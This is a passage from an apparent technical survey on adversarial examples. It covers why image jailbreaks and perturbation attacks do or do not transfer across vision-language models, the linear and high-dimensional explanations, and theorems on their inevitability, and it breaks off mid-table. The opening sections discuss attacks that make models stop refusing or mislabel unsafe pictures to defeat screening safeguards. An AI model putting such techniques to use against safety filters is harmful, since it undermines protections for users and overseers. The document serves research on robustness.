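They conjecture that an image may give an attacker enough freedom to fool eight models with eight unrelated tricks, without finding anything the models have in common. Their images had 512 × 512 × 3 values, which allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ different pictures. The best-known text jailbreak chooses 20 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{100}$ combinations. If so, a high input dimension makes a full-access attack easier but a transfer attack harder.

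In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation that centres on the projection between the encoder and the language model. Each developer trains this part separately, and two models can represent the same information in very different vectors. Suppose one model computes its answer as $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is an internal vector and $w$ is a list of weights. A second model has both $\phi$ and $w$ rotated in the same way, so it gives the same answer to every input. A perturbation added to the input then has exactly the same effect on both models, but one added to the internal vector does not, because it points in the wrong direction for the second model.

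If two models differ only by a random rotation of their *H*-dimensional internal space, the best internal perturbation for the first model affects the second on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much, and is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. The paper acknowledges that real models differ by more than a random rotation, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect in real models.

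The experiments also suggest that the projection helps prevent transfer. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different models produced for the same pictures and found that no two models had similar vectors just after the projection. When they applied the perturbation directly to those vectors, bypassing the encoder and the projection, the attack transferred between language models. They conclude that an image acts on a language model like a disturbance of its internal vectors, and that this is why image jailbreaks fail to transfer.

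That conclusion does not hold for all altered images, since O-Attack's images transferred to 24 models. The two sets of results are compatible if transfer depends on the attacker's aim. O-Attack changes what the model recognizes in an image. Developers train each projection so that the vectors for a market scene lead its own language model to write about a market. An attacker who produces the right vectors in the encoder therefore need not know how the projection works. The jailbreak images were meant to control the model's output. Vectors that stop one language model from refusing requests need not correspond to any scene, and another model's projection is not trained to preserve their effect. This would also explain why sharing an encoder did not help the jailbreak images transfer.

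The explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because these studies did not pursue both aims on the same models with the same budget. The standards for success also differed. A jailbreak image had to work for many requests and produce answers that were both harmful and useful, while a caption only had to be more than half similar to another. Earlier reports of transferable jailbreaks sometimes used weaker tests. Schaeffer and colleagues took an example from one such report and showed that the target model gave almost the same harmful answer without the image.

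When a model is used to screen pictures, an attack that makes it mistake an unsafe picture for a harmless one can defeat the safeguard without a jailbreak.

### Outlines of the target in the perturbation

Transferable perturbations contain traces of the target scene, as would be expected if they work by changing how the encoder represents the image. When Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations from O-Attack, contours and object shapes from the target photograph became visible. Those from M-Attack and FOA-Attack looked more broken up. Li and colleagues had found a similar contrast between M-Attack and still earlier methods. The perturbations that failed on commercial models were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable structure. In up to 76% of those failures on Gemini 2.0, the model used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", as if it had detected the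 noise but no subject in it.

The attacks that transfer best make small changes, at most 16 steps out of 255 for any value, but the patterns they produce contain content a person would recognise. Researchers often call adversarial perturbations low-level, meaning fine pixel patterns without such content. That description may still suit many perturbations computed against a single network.

The evidence for outlines consists mainly of selected pictures. The method makes outlines likely, because a perturbation that has to resemble the target under many random crops will tend to contain the target's parts. The mixed descriptions, such as the sheep in a Yamaha truck, are also what one would expect from two overlaid pictures. Researchers could measure how much the visible outlines contribute by adding a faint copy of the target photograph under the same limit on pixel changes and comparing the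 success rates. A person looking at the altered image sees a motorboat with some noise, while most of the models describe sheep. The outlines help explain which scene a model describes, but not why such faint changes outweigh the original photograph.

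## Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in a 2014 paper, where they argued that perturbations work because the effects of many tiny changes add up.

### The linear argument

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. A perturbation δ changes this sum by $w \cdot \delta$. The argument has three premises:

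1. Near a given image, the model's output behaves almost like a weighted sum.
2. Every pixel value can change by ε without anyone noticing.
3. The attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that all the terms push the sum the same way.

The sum then changes by $\varepsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$, or ε*md*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a given *m*, this change grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, *d*, even though ε stays fixed. So in a large enough image, changes too small to see can produce a large change in the output.

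Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, where steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The sum responds to whatever matches its weights, even if everything else in the picture is much stronger.

The argument's first premise is that neural networks behave almost linearly. Developers choose components that make them do so because such networks are easier to train. One common component, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The second premise is that a classifier has no good reason to react to pixel differences so small that an image file would round them away.

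Their main evidence was that the sign step works on deep networks, although it is the best step only for a linear function. At a budget of 0.1, for example, it raised the error rate of a network trained on CIFAR-10 to 87%. This supports the first premise but doesn't establish it, because the step can also work on a curved function if the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction.

### Weights shrink as the number of inputs grows

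Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that *m* shrinks as *d* grows, so the effect grows more slowly than *d*. Before training, developers set a unit's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals from shrinking or growing too much as they pass through many layers. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the effect grows as $\varepsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Quadrupling the number of values in an image therefore doubles the effect.

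The same law holds for other ways of measuring a perturbation. If a function is linear with gradient *g*, the most that a perturbation can add to it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Mathematicians call $\|g\|_q$ the dual norm. For a maximum-norm budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of *g*'s entries, and for a Euclidean budget, it is the Euclidean length of *g*.

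To compare image sizes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume that the change a person can notice per pixel stays constant as *d* grows. A maximum-norm budget then stays at ε, while a Euclidean budget grows to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, and in general the budget is $\varepsilon d^{1/p}$. If a typical entry of the gradient has size $|g|$, the effect is proportional to

$$\varepsilon d^{1/p} \times d^{1/q}|g| = \varepsilon d\,|g|$$

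whichever norm is used. To keep the effect from growing, the entries would have to shrink as fast as $1/d$, but the usual starting weights shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The assumption about perception is a simplification, since no norm tracks human vision well. It may understate what an attacker can do at high resolution, because more pixels on a screen of fixed size make the noise finer, and the eye blurs finer noise more.

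### One unit at three image sizes

If a single unit has $d$ independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, their average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights therefore changes the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which grows with the square root of $d$.

If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of their total is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is about 1, so the total is typically about 0.03 above or below zero. If the picture's own values have a root mean square of 0.5, the output from the picture itself is typically about 0.5 above or below zero, at any image size.

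| Image | Values | Typical output | Change, random signs | Change, aligned signs | Aligned change per value that cancels the typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 5.7/255 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 2.9/255 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 9.7 | 0.4/255 |

In the smallest image, the aligned perturbation has slightly more effect than the picture. In the largest, it has about 19 times the picture's effect, and changing each value by less than half a step out of 255 is enough to cancel the picture's contribution.

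### Why random noise does so little

The table helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise much less effective than computed perturbations. Random signs would almost never reverse a typical output of 0.5, because it is about 16 standard deviations of the random change. In the 224 by 224 image, aligning the signs makes changes of the same size about 310 times as effective.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar result for Euclidean length in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary between two labels is flat or gently curved near an image, noise in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. For an image with $d = 150{,}528$ values, this factor is about 388.

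They also considered an attacker who can search only among combinations of *m* random directions. The smallest perturbation this attacker can find is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one overall. If *m* is 1% of *d*, the factor is only about 10, so the attacker can still find a fairly small perturbation.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested adversarial and random perturbations on the same images. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10. In the median pair, a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. At least one of the 2,000 succeeded on 0.17% of these images when the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, on 2.6% when they were up to five times as long,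 and on 41% when they were up to ten times as long.

The contrast was sharper on larger images. ResNet50, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, was vulnerable on 94% of test images, but random perturbations up to ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of those images. For VGG19, another ImageNet classifier, the figures were 97% and 1.4%.

Sutton and colleagues explain this with a flat boundary at distance *r* from the image. If the noise is drawn evenly from a ball of radius *R* around the image, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

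$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

which shrinks exponentially with *d*. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, it comes to about one in ten million. With 2,000 tries per image, noise should then succeed on at most 0.02% of images, far below the 41% observed. The flat boundary explains why random failures are rarer than adversarial ones, but it makes them much too rare. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed the smallest perturbation.

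The exponential decline also depends on the noise keeping the same Euclidean length as *d* grows. Under a fixed maximum-norm budget, the noise's length grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the chance of a failure may not shrink. For the unit in the worked example, random signs change the output by about 0.03 at every image size.

Random failures are rare partly because there is a gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues analyse an artificial problem in which two classes touch along a flat face, and random noise keeps causing errors no matter how high the dimension. A classifier that withstands random noise probably has some space between typical images and its decision boundary, but a computed perturbation may still cross that space easily.

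Training on random noise also gives little protection against the sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random changes of up to 0.25 to each pixel value. When tested on digits altered by the sign step, these networks misclassified 86% or 90% of them, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

In a linear model, adding random noise to an altered image would hardly weaken the attack, since the noise would shift an output change of 9.7 by only about 0.03. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) conjectures that noise greatly weakens perturbations against vision-language models, because each perturbation depends on particular sensitive directions. If that is true for noise about as large as the perturbation, these models must be far from linear around the altered images.

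### From one unit to a whole network

In most networks, a single unit receives only part of the image. Each unit in the first layer of Gemma 3's encoder receives the 588 values of one patch, so by the same formula an aligned perturbation of 8/255 would change its output by about 0.6. Later layers combine thousands of patches, where these effects may add up.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that tiny changes also add up in a broad class of ReLU networks with the usual random starting weights. The class includes convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A pixel can influence the output along many paths through the network, and the scale of the starting weights exactly offsets the number of paths. The Euclidean length of the gradient therefore does not depend on the image size, and the sum of its absolute entries grows as $\sqrt{d}$, as in the single unit. The proof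 does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are used in most current vision encoders.

These results concern the gradient at one point. For the changes to add up as predicted, the gradient must also stay much the same along the whole perturbation. Several papers prove this for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks whose layers get narrower, and *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) covers wide networks with two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to more layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers convolutional networks that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of the output.

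Their argument combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output for the original image is at most *a* in absolute value.
- The gradient there has a Euclidean length of at least *C*.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from the image, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

Anywhere within that distance, the gradient is therefore at least 2*C*/3 long. An attacker who follows it downhill for a distance of 2*a*/*C* lowers the output by at least $(2a/C) \times (2C/3) = 4a/3$. This is more than *a*, so a positive output becomes negative. Daniely and Mehalel show, with a slightly longer proof, that a single gradient step is also enough.

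The required perturbation has a Euclidean length of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ times a constant that depends on the network's design. For a 224 by 224 image with a length of 194, this is 0.5 times the constant. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about a third of one step out of 255.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth components, so it does not cover the ReLU. A more important limitation is that it applies to random networks, which are untrained. The result shows that networks start out vulnerable. Training would therefore have to remove the weakness, and ordinary training does little to encourage this directly.

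### When the picture's own signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument leaves out the growth of the image's own contribution, $w \cdot x$. If weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as an image grows, both $w \cdot x$ and the perturbation's contribution, $w \cdot \delta$, grow in proportion to *d*. Their ratio stays the same, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

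They tested this with two linear classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One took images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the other took the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The second length is greater only because the perturbation covers more pixels. The root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.16 in both cases.

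In the worked unit above, by contrast, the picture's output stays at 0.5 while the perturbation's effect grows, because the weights are random and unrelated to the picture, so the picture's contributions mostly cancel. The weights learned from the enlarged digits look like an enlarged copy of the original weights and match the digits' strokes, so the picture's contributions add up as the perturbation's do.

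Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A trained linear classifier ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes.

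If each of those 5,000 pixels has a weight of 1, the score is 0 for black and 5,000 for white, with the boundary at 2,500. Aligned changes of 8/255 move the score by only 157, too little to push either image across the boundary, even though the problem has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear. High dimensionality and linearity are therefore not sufficient for an attack to succeed. The total change in the score must also be large compared with the image's distance from the boundary.

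### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which images barely vary. The tilt changes almost none of its classifications but brings the boundary close to the images.

Suppose each image has two pixel values. The first is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the second is always 0.5. A boundary that depends only on the first value lies halfway between the classes, 0.5 away from every image. If this boundary is tilted by 80° around the point midway between the classes, it still classifies every image correctly, because the second value never varies. But its distance from each image falls to $0.5 \times \cos 80°$, or about 0.087. An attacker can then push an image to the boundary by changing the first value by about 0.015 and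 the second by about 0.086, and any further change in that direction crosses it.

Data that vary slightly in the second direction give nearly the same result. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance is one million times smaller along the direction of tilt than across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

Classifiers may tilt in this way when they overfit, fitting accidents of the training examples. The researchers replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. They trained one classifier with regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, and one without it. The regularised classifier tilted by about 3° from the boundary midway between the average images of the two classes. The unregularised one tilted by about 87° to classify every noisy training image correctly, and barely visible perturbations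 could mislead it. On the handwritten digits, the tilt ranged from 4° with strong regularisation to 83° with weak regularisation, and an intermediate amount of regularisation gave the lowest test error.

Regularisation helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. In another test, the researchers first rescaled the digit images so that they varied equally in every direction, which magnified tiny variations. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about $10^{-18}$ could change its answer.

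Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, but they did not test this. In their account, dimension still matters indirectly, because an image with more pixels usually has more directions in which natural pictures barely vary.

### Whether networks are linear enough

The linear argument also needs the network to be almost linear between the original image and the altered one. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space and changes slope where two regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the near-linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using a method that finds every such change along a straight line between two images.

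The line from a test image to its sign-step version crossed many linear pieces. On one of the two image sets, it typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. The researchers conclude that their results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

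The findings rule out exact linearity, but they are less decisive about whether small effects add up. The total change in the loss along the line is

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x L(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

so only the part of the gradient that points along δ counts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting the sum. A better test would compare the rise in loss that the first gradient predicts with the actual rise.

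Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and found that average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly for every method. Penalising large gradients also protected the networks about as well as training them on perturbed images, even against attacks with many steps. But these tests changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of 8/255, and any smooth function looks more linear over a shorter distance. Curvature clearly matters over longer distances, since Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks nearly always failed with a single step and nearly always worked with repeated steps.

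Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. This fits better with the view that vulnerability depends on the size of the gradient than with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". A function that is nearly flat around an image is both close to linear and hard to attack.

### Training can remove the dependence on dimension

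Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the square-root law still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, then trained networks of similar structure, with the same number of parameters, at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grew as $\sqrt{d}$, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable.

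The team then trained networks on images perturbed by projected gradient descent, which acts as regularisation. As they increased its strength, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared. Accuracy changed little at first, but began to fall at about the strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared.

The copied pixels may explain why Tanay and Griffin found no such growth in their linear classifiers. Suppose an enlarged image contains *k* copies of each original pixel. A linear classifier can keep its old outputs by dividing each weight equally among the copies. The sum of the absolute weights stays the same, and so does the effect of an aligned perturbation. With independent random weights of the usual size, the sum is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large, or eight times for an enlargement from 32 to 256 pixels per side. The excess comes from differences between the weights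 on copies of the same pixel. These differences don't affect the output for an unaltered enlarged image, because the copies have the same value, but an attacker can set them to different values.

A network with high-dimensional inputs can therefore have many sensitivities that its task doesn't require, and standard starting weights create them. Ordinary training appears to leave many of them in place. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images, and the gap widened in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. They suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return towards their initial values.

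Images enlarged by copying pixels are a special case because they lack the detail of real high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks on real images need less distortion per pixel as resolution rises, but they leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

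## Theorems that say such perturbations must exist, and tests on real images

The linear argument depends on how networks respond to pixels. Other theorems rely instead on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They imply that if the inputs are spread out enough, most inputs lie close to an adversarial example for any classifier, whatever its design or training. If photographs met these conditions, no defence could fully work.

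### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Images of random static show the effect. Suppose each of *d* pixel values is drawn evenly and independently from 0 to 1, and we split the images by whether their average value is above or below 0.5. The Euclidean distance from an image to the dividing surface is the gap between the sum of its values and *d*/2, divided by √*d*. The sum has a standard deviation of √(*d*/12), so this distance is typically about 0.29, however large *d* is. Two random images are about √(*d*/6) apart, which is 158 for 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can move a typical image of that size into the other half by changing each value by about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

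The same holds for any other way of halving the cube. Let *A* be a set that fills at least half of it, in one piece or in many, and let $A_\varepsilon$ contain every point within Euclidean distance ε of *A*. Then

$$\text{vol}(A_\varepsilon) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 this is 99.3% of the cube in any dimension, although the cube's diagonal has length √*d*.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use this bound and a similar one for a sphere of radius 1. On the sphere, the share of points within distance ε of *A*, measured along the surface, is at least $1 - \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$. In 500 dimensions, 95% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of *A*. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, by which a hemisphere grows least when expanded, of all sets with half the sphere's area. In high dimensions,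 expanding even a hemisphere by a small distance covers nearly the whole sphere.

### Two spheres and a tiny error rate

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which they could calculate these effects. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with a fixed number between 1 and 1.3 classifies every point correctly.

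The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

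Geometry explains how errors can be so rare and still so close. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from a typical point, on average, if they all sit in one cap around a pole, and the average distance is then about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles their distance. With 100 times as many dimensions, both distances would be a tenth as large.

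The team trained 60 networks with three different designs, and their errors were about as far away as the formula allows. The only way to push errors farther away on this problem is to make fewer of them. Adversarial examples are still avoidable here, because one of the designs, which squares its internal values, learned a perfect rule when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points, the same design had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$ but still had adversarial examples.

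Real images don't follow the formula so closely. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of handwritten digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so a classifier with about as many errors could have them about five times farther away. Unlike the sphere, which extends equally in all directions, the digits vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest.

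### From a small error region to most inputs

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended this kind of result to any space with concentration of measure. They assume only that the classifier has some fixed error rate, such as 1%.

The argument applies concentration twice. Suppose the errors fill 1% of the cube. By a slightly sharper form of the bound above, expanding any set with half the volume by 0.93 covers 99% of the cube. At least half the cube must lie within 0.93 of an error. Otherwise, the points farther away would fill more than half the cube, and expanding them by 0.93 would reach some errors, which is impossible because those points are more than 0.93 from every error. Expanding the half near the errors by another 0.93 covers 99% of the cube, so 99% of points lie within 1.86 of an error. For a 224 by 224 image, that is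 a change of about 1.2 steps out of 255 in each value.

This theorem counts a change as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. It covers every space in which the *d* parts of an input are independent of one another, and changing about √*d* of them is enough to cause an error. For such spaces, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find the changes. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the space of real images is concentrated.

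### A theorem for every classifier on the cube

Shafahi and colleagues do not need the classifier to make mistakes. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- The images of a class have a probability density on the cube $[0,1]^d$ that never exceeds a peak value *U*. Random static has a density of 1 everywhere.
- The classifier gives every point of the cube some label, and gives this class's label to at most half of the cube.

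A random image from the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a typo and take the version above from the proof.

In the proof, a point is safe if the classifier gives it the class's label and every point with a different label is more than ε away. Points with other labels fill at least half the cube, so by concentration of measure the safe points fill at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of it. The probability that an image drawn from the class is safe is therefore at most *U* times that volume.

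For random static, where *U* = 1, at least 99.3% of images are misclassified, or can be made so by a change of distance 1 or less. This holds even for a perfect classifier, because any answer other than the original image's class counts as an error under the theorem, even if the altered image truly belongs to another class.

The result also depends on measuring distance with the Euclidean norm. Suppose a classifier labels an image only by whether its first pixel value exceeds 0.5. A Euclidean change of just over 0.5 can always reverse the label. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, however, an attack succeeds only if that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of random static images. So even when inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, high dimension does not make adversarial examples inevitable under the maximum norm, which most attacks on vision-language models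 use.

### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs look nothing like static, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a more realistic model of them. They assume that a generator turns *k* random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, as some image-generating networks do. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the *k* numbers by a distance *r* moves the image by at most *Lr*. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share with an adversarial example within distance η is at least

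$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2*L* this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their typical length is about √*k*, like that of the random numbers, then 2*L* is 20% of an image's length when *k* = 100 and *L* = 1.

The number of pixels does not appear in this bound. Adversarial examples are close when *k*, the number of independent ways in which the images vary, is large. A companion theorem shows that perturbations can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, then under similar conditions at least 73% of images have a perturbation of length 2*L* that changes both classifiers' answers.

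The team compared the bound with real networks, using generators they had trained with *k* = 100 on two sets of small photographs. For pictures of house numbers, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial example within a distance of 36% of the typical image length. Changes of 0.4% to 1.4% of that length were enough to fool the networks on a quarter of the images. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 10%, but the same share of images fooled two ordinary networks after changes of about 0.02%, and one network trained on perturbed images after changes of 0.2%. The real adversarial examples were therefore 26 to 500 times closer to the original images than the theorem requires. Even if photographs meet the theorem's conditions, most of the vulnerability must have some other cause.

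The four results differ mainly in what they assume:

| Theorem | Inputs | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over two spheres | Any that makes some errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space with concentration of measure | Any that makes some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | A density on the cube with a limited peak | Any, if the class's label fills at most half the cube |
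| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with many random inputs | Any, if no class holds more than half the images |

### Whether image classes are spread out

The peak density *U* measures how concentrated a class is. A class spread evenly over a region of volume *V* has *U* = 1/*V*. If that region is a cube covering half the range of every pixel value, its volume is $2^{-d}$, so *U* is $2^d$. The theorem then guarantees nothing until πε² is close to *d* ln 2, which means changing each value by about 0.47 of its range, enough to replace the picture with a different one.

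Shafahi and colleagues studied how *U* changes as images grow by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a *b* by *b* block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as vulnerable, per pixel, at every size. This is because a classifier for small digits can be applied to the block averages, and an attacker must change the large image by at least *b*ε to change those averages by a total length of ε. In their theorem, the growth of *U* exactly cancels the effect of the added dimensions.

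Classifiers with ordinary training became more vulnerable as the digits grew, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, which uses perturbed images, the perturbation length needed to mislead the digit classifiers doubled each time the image width doubled, as the proof predicts for the best classifier. The extra vulnerability on larger digits therefore came from ordinary training.

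A second comparison kept the dimension nearly fixed. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072. Classifiers of the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more complex and more spread out, which makes *U* smaller. But they did not measure *U*, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

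The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several attempts to estimate how concentrated real image sets are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say such studies have used only small images, mainly handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so they cannot show what happens as resolution rises.

### Why localized classes may allow robust classifiers

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question round and asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

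When images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, a classifier can withstand perturbations of length ε only if nearly all images of some class lie at least ε inside the region with that class's label. In d dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the region's volume. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in $10^{14}$. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its surface, so a class can be safe only if nearly all its images lie in the tiny fraction that remains.

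Localization alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated, meaning that images of one class rarely fall within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier gives a class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, except where these expanded regions overlap.

In their example on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole, and its density grows without limit towards the pole. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, nearly all of which is far from the pole in high dimensions. A flat cut near the edge of the first class is a robust classifier. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because their bound doesn't apply when *U* is infinite, as it is for the first class.

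Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are localized, since people classify them well despite small perturbations. Their proof shows only that a robust classifier exists, and finding it may be much harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes learning problems where a learner could identify a robust classifier from enough data, but no algorithm of a certain broad type can find it efficiently. Zhao also thinks that the geometry of the sphere alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

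### Measuring localization in real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both premises, that classes are spread out and that more dimensions make attacks easier, in June 2026. They used three sets of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by 10 image generators. The task is to tell which generator made each one.

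The original images are at least 512 by 512 pixels. The team shrank them to several sizes, so each version showed the same scene in a different number of dimensions.

To measure localization, they drew the smallest box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary most and least (the principal components). They then calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}$$

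so that the box fills a share $e^{-\lambda d}$ of the volume of the cube. If λ stayed constant, the volume would already shrink exponentially with dimension. It rose:

| Average λ of the classes | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
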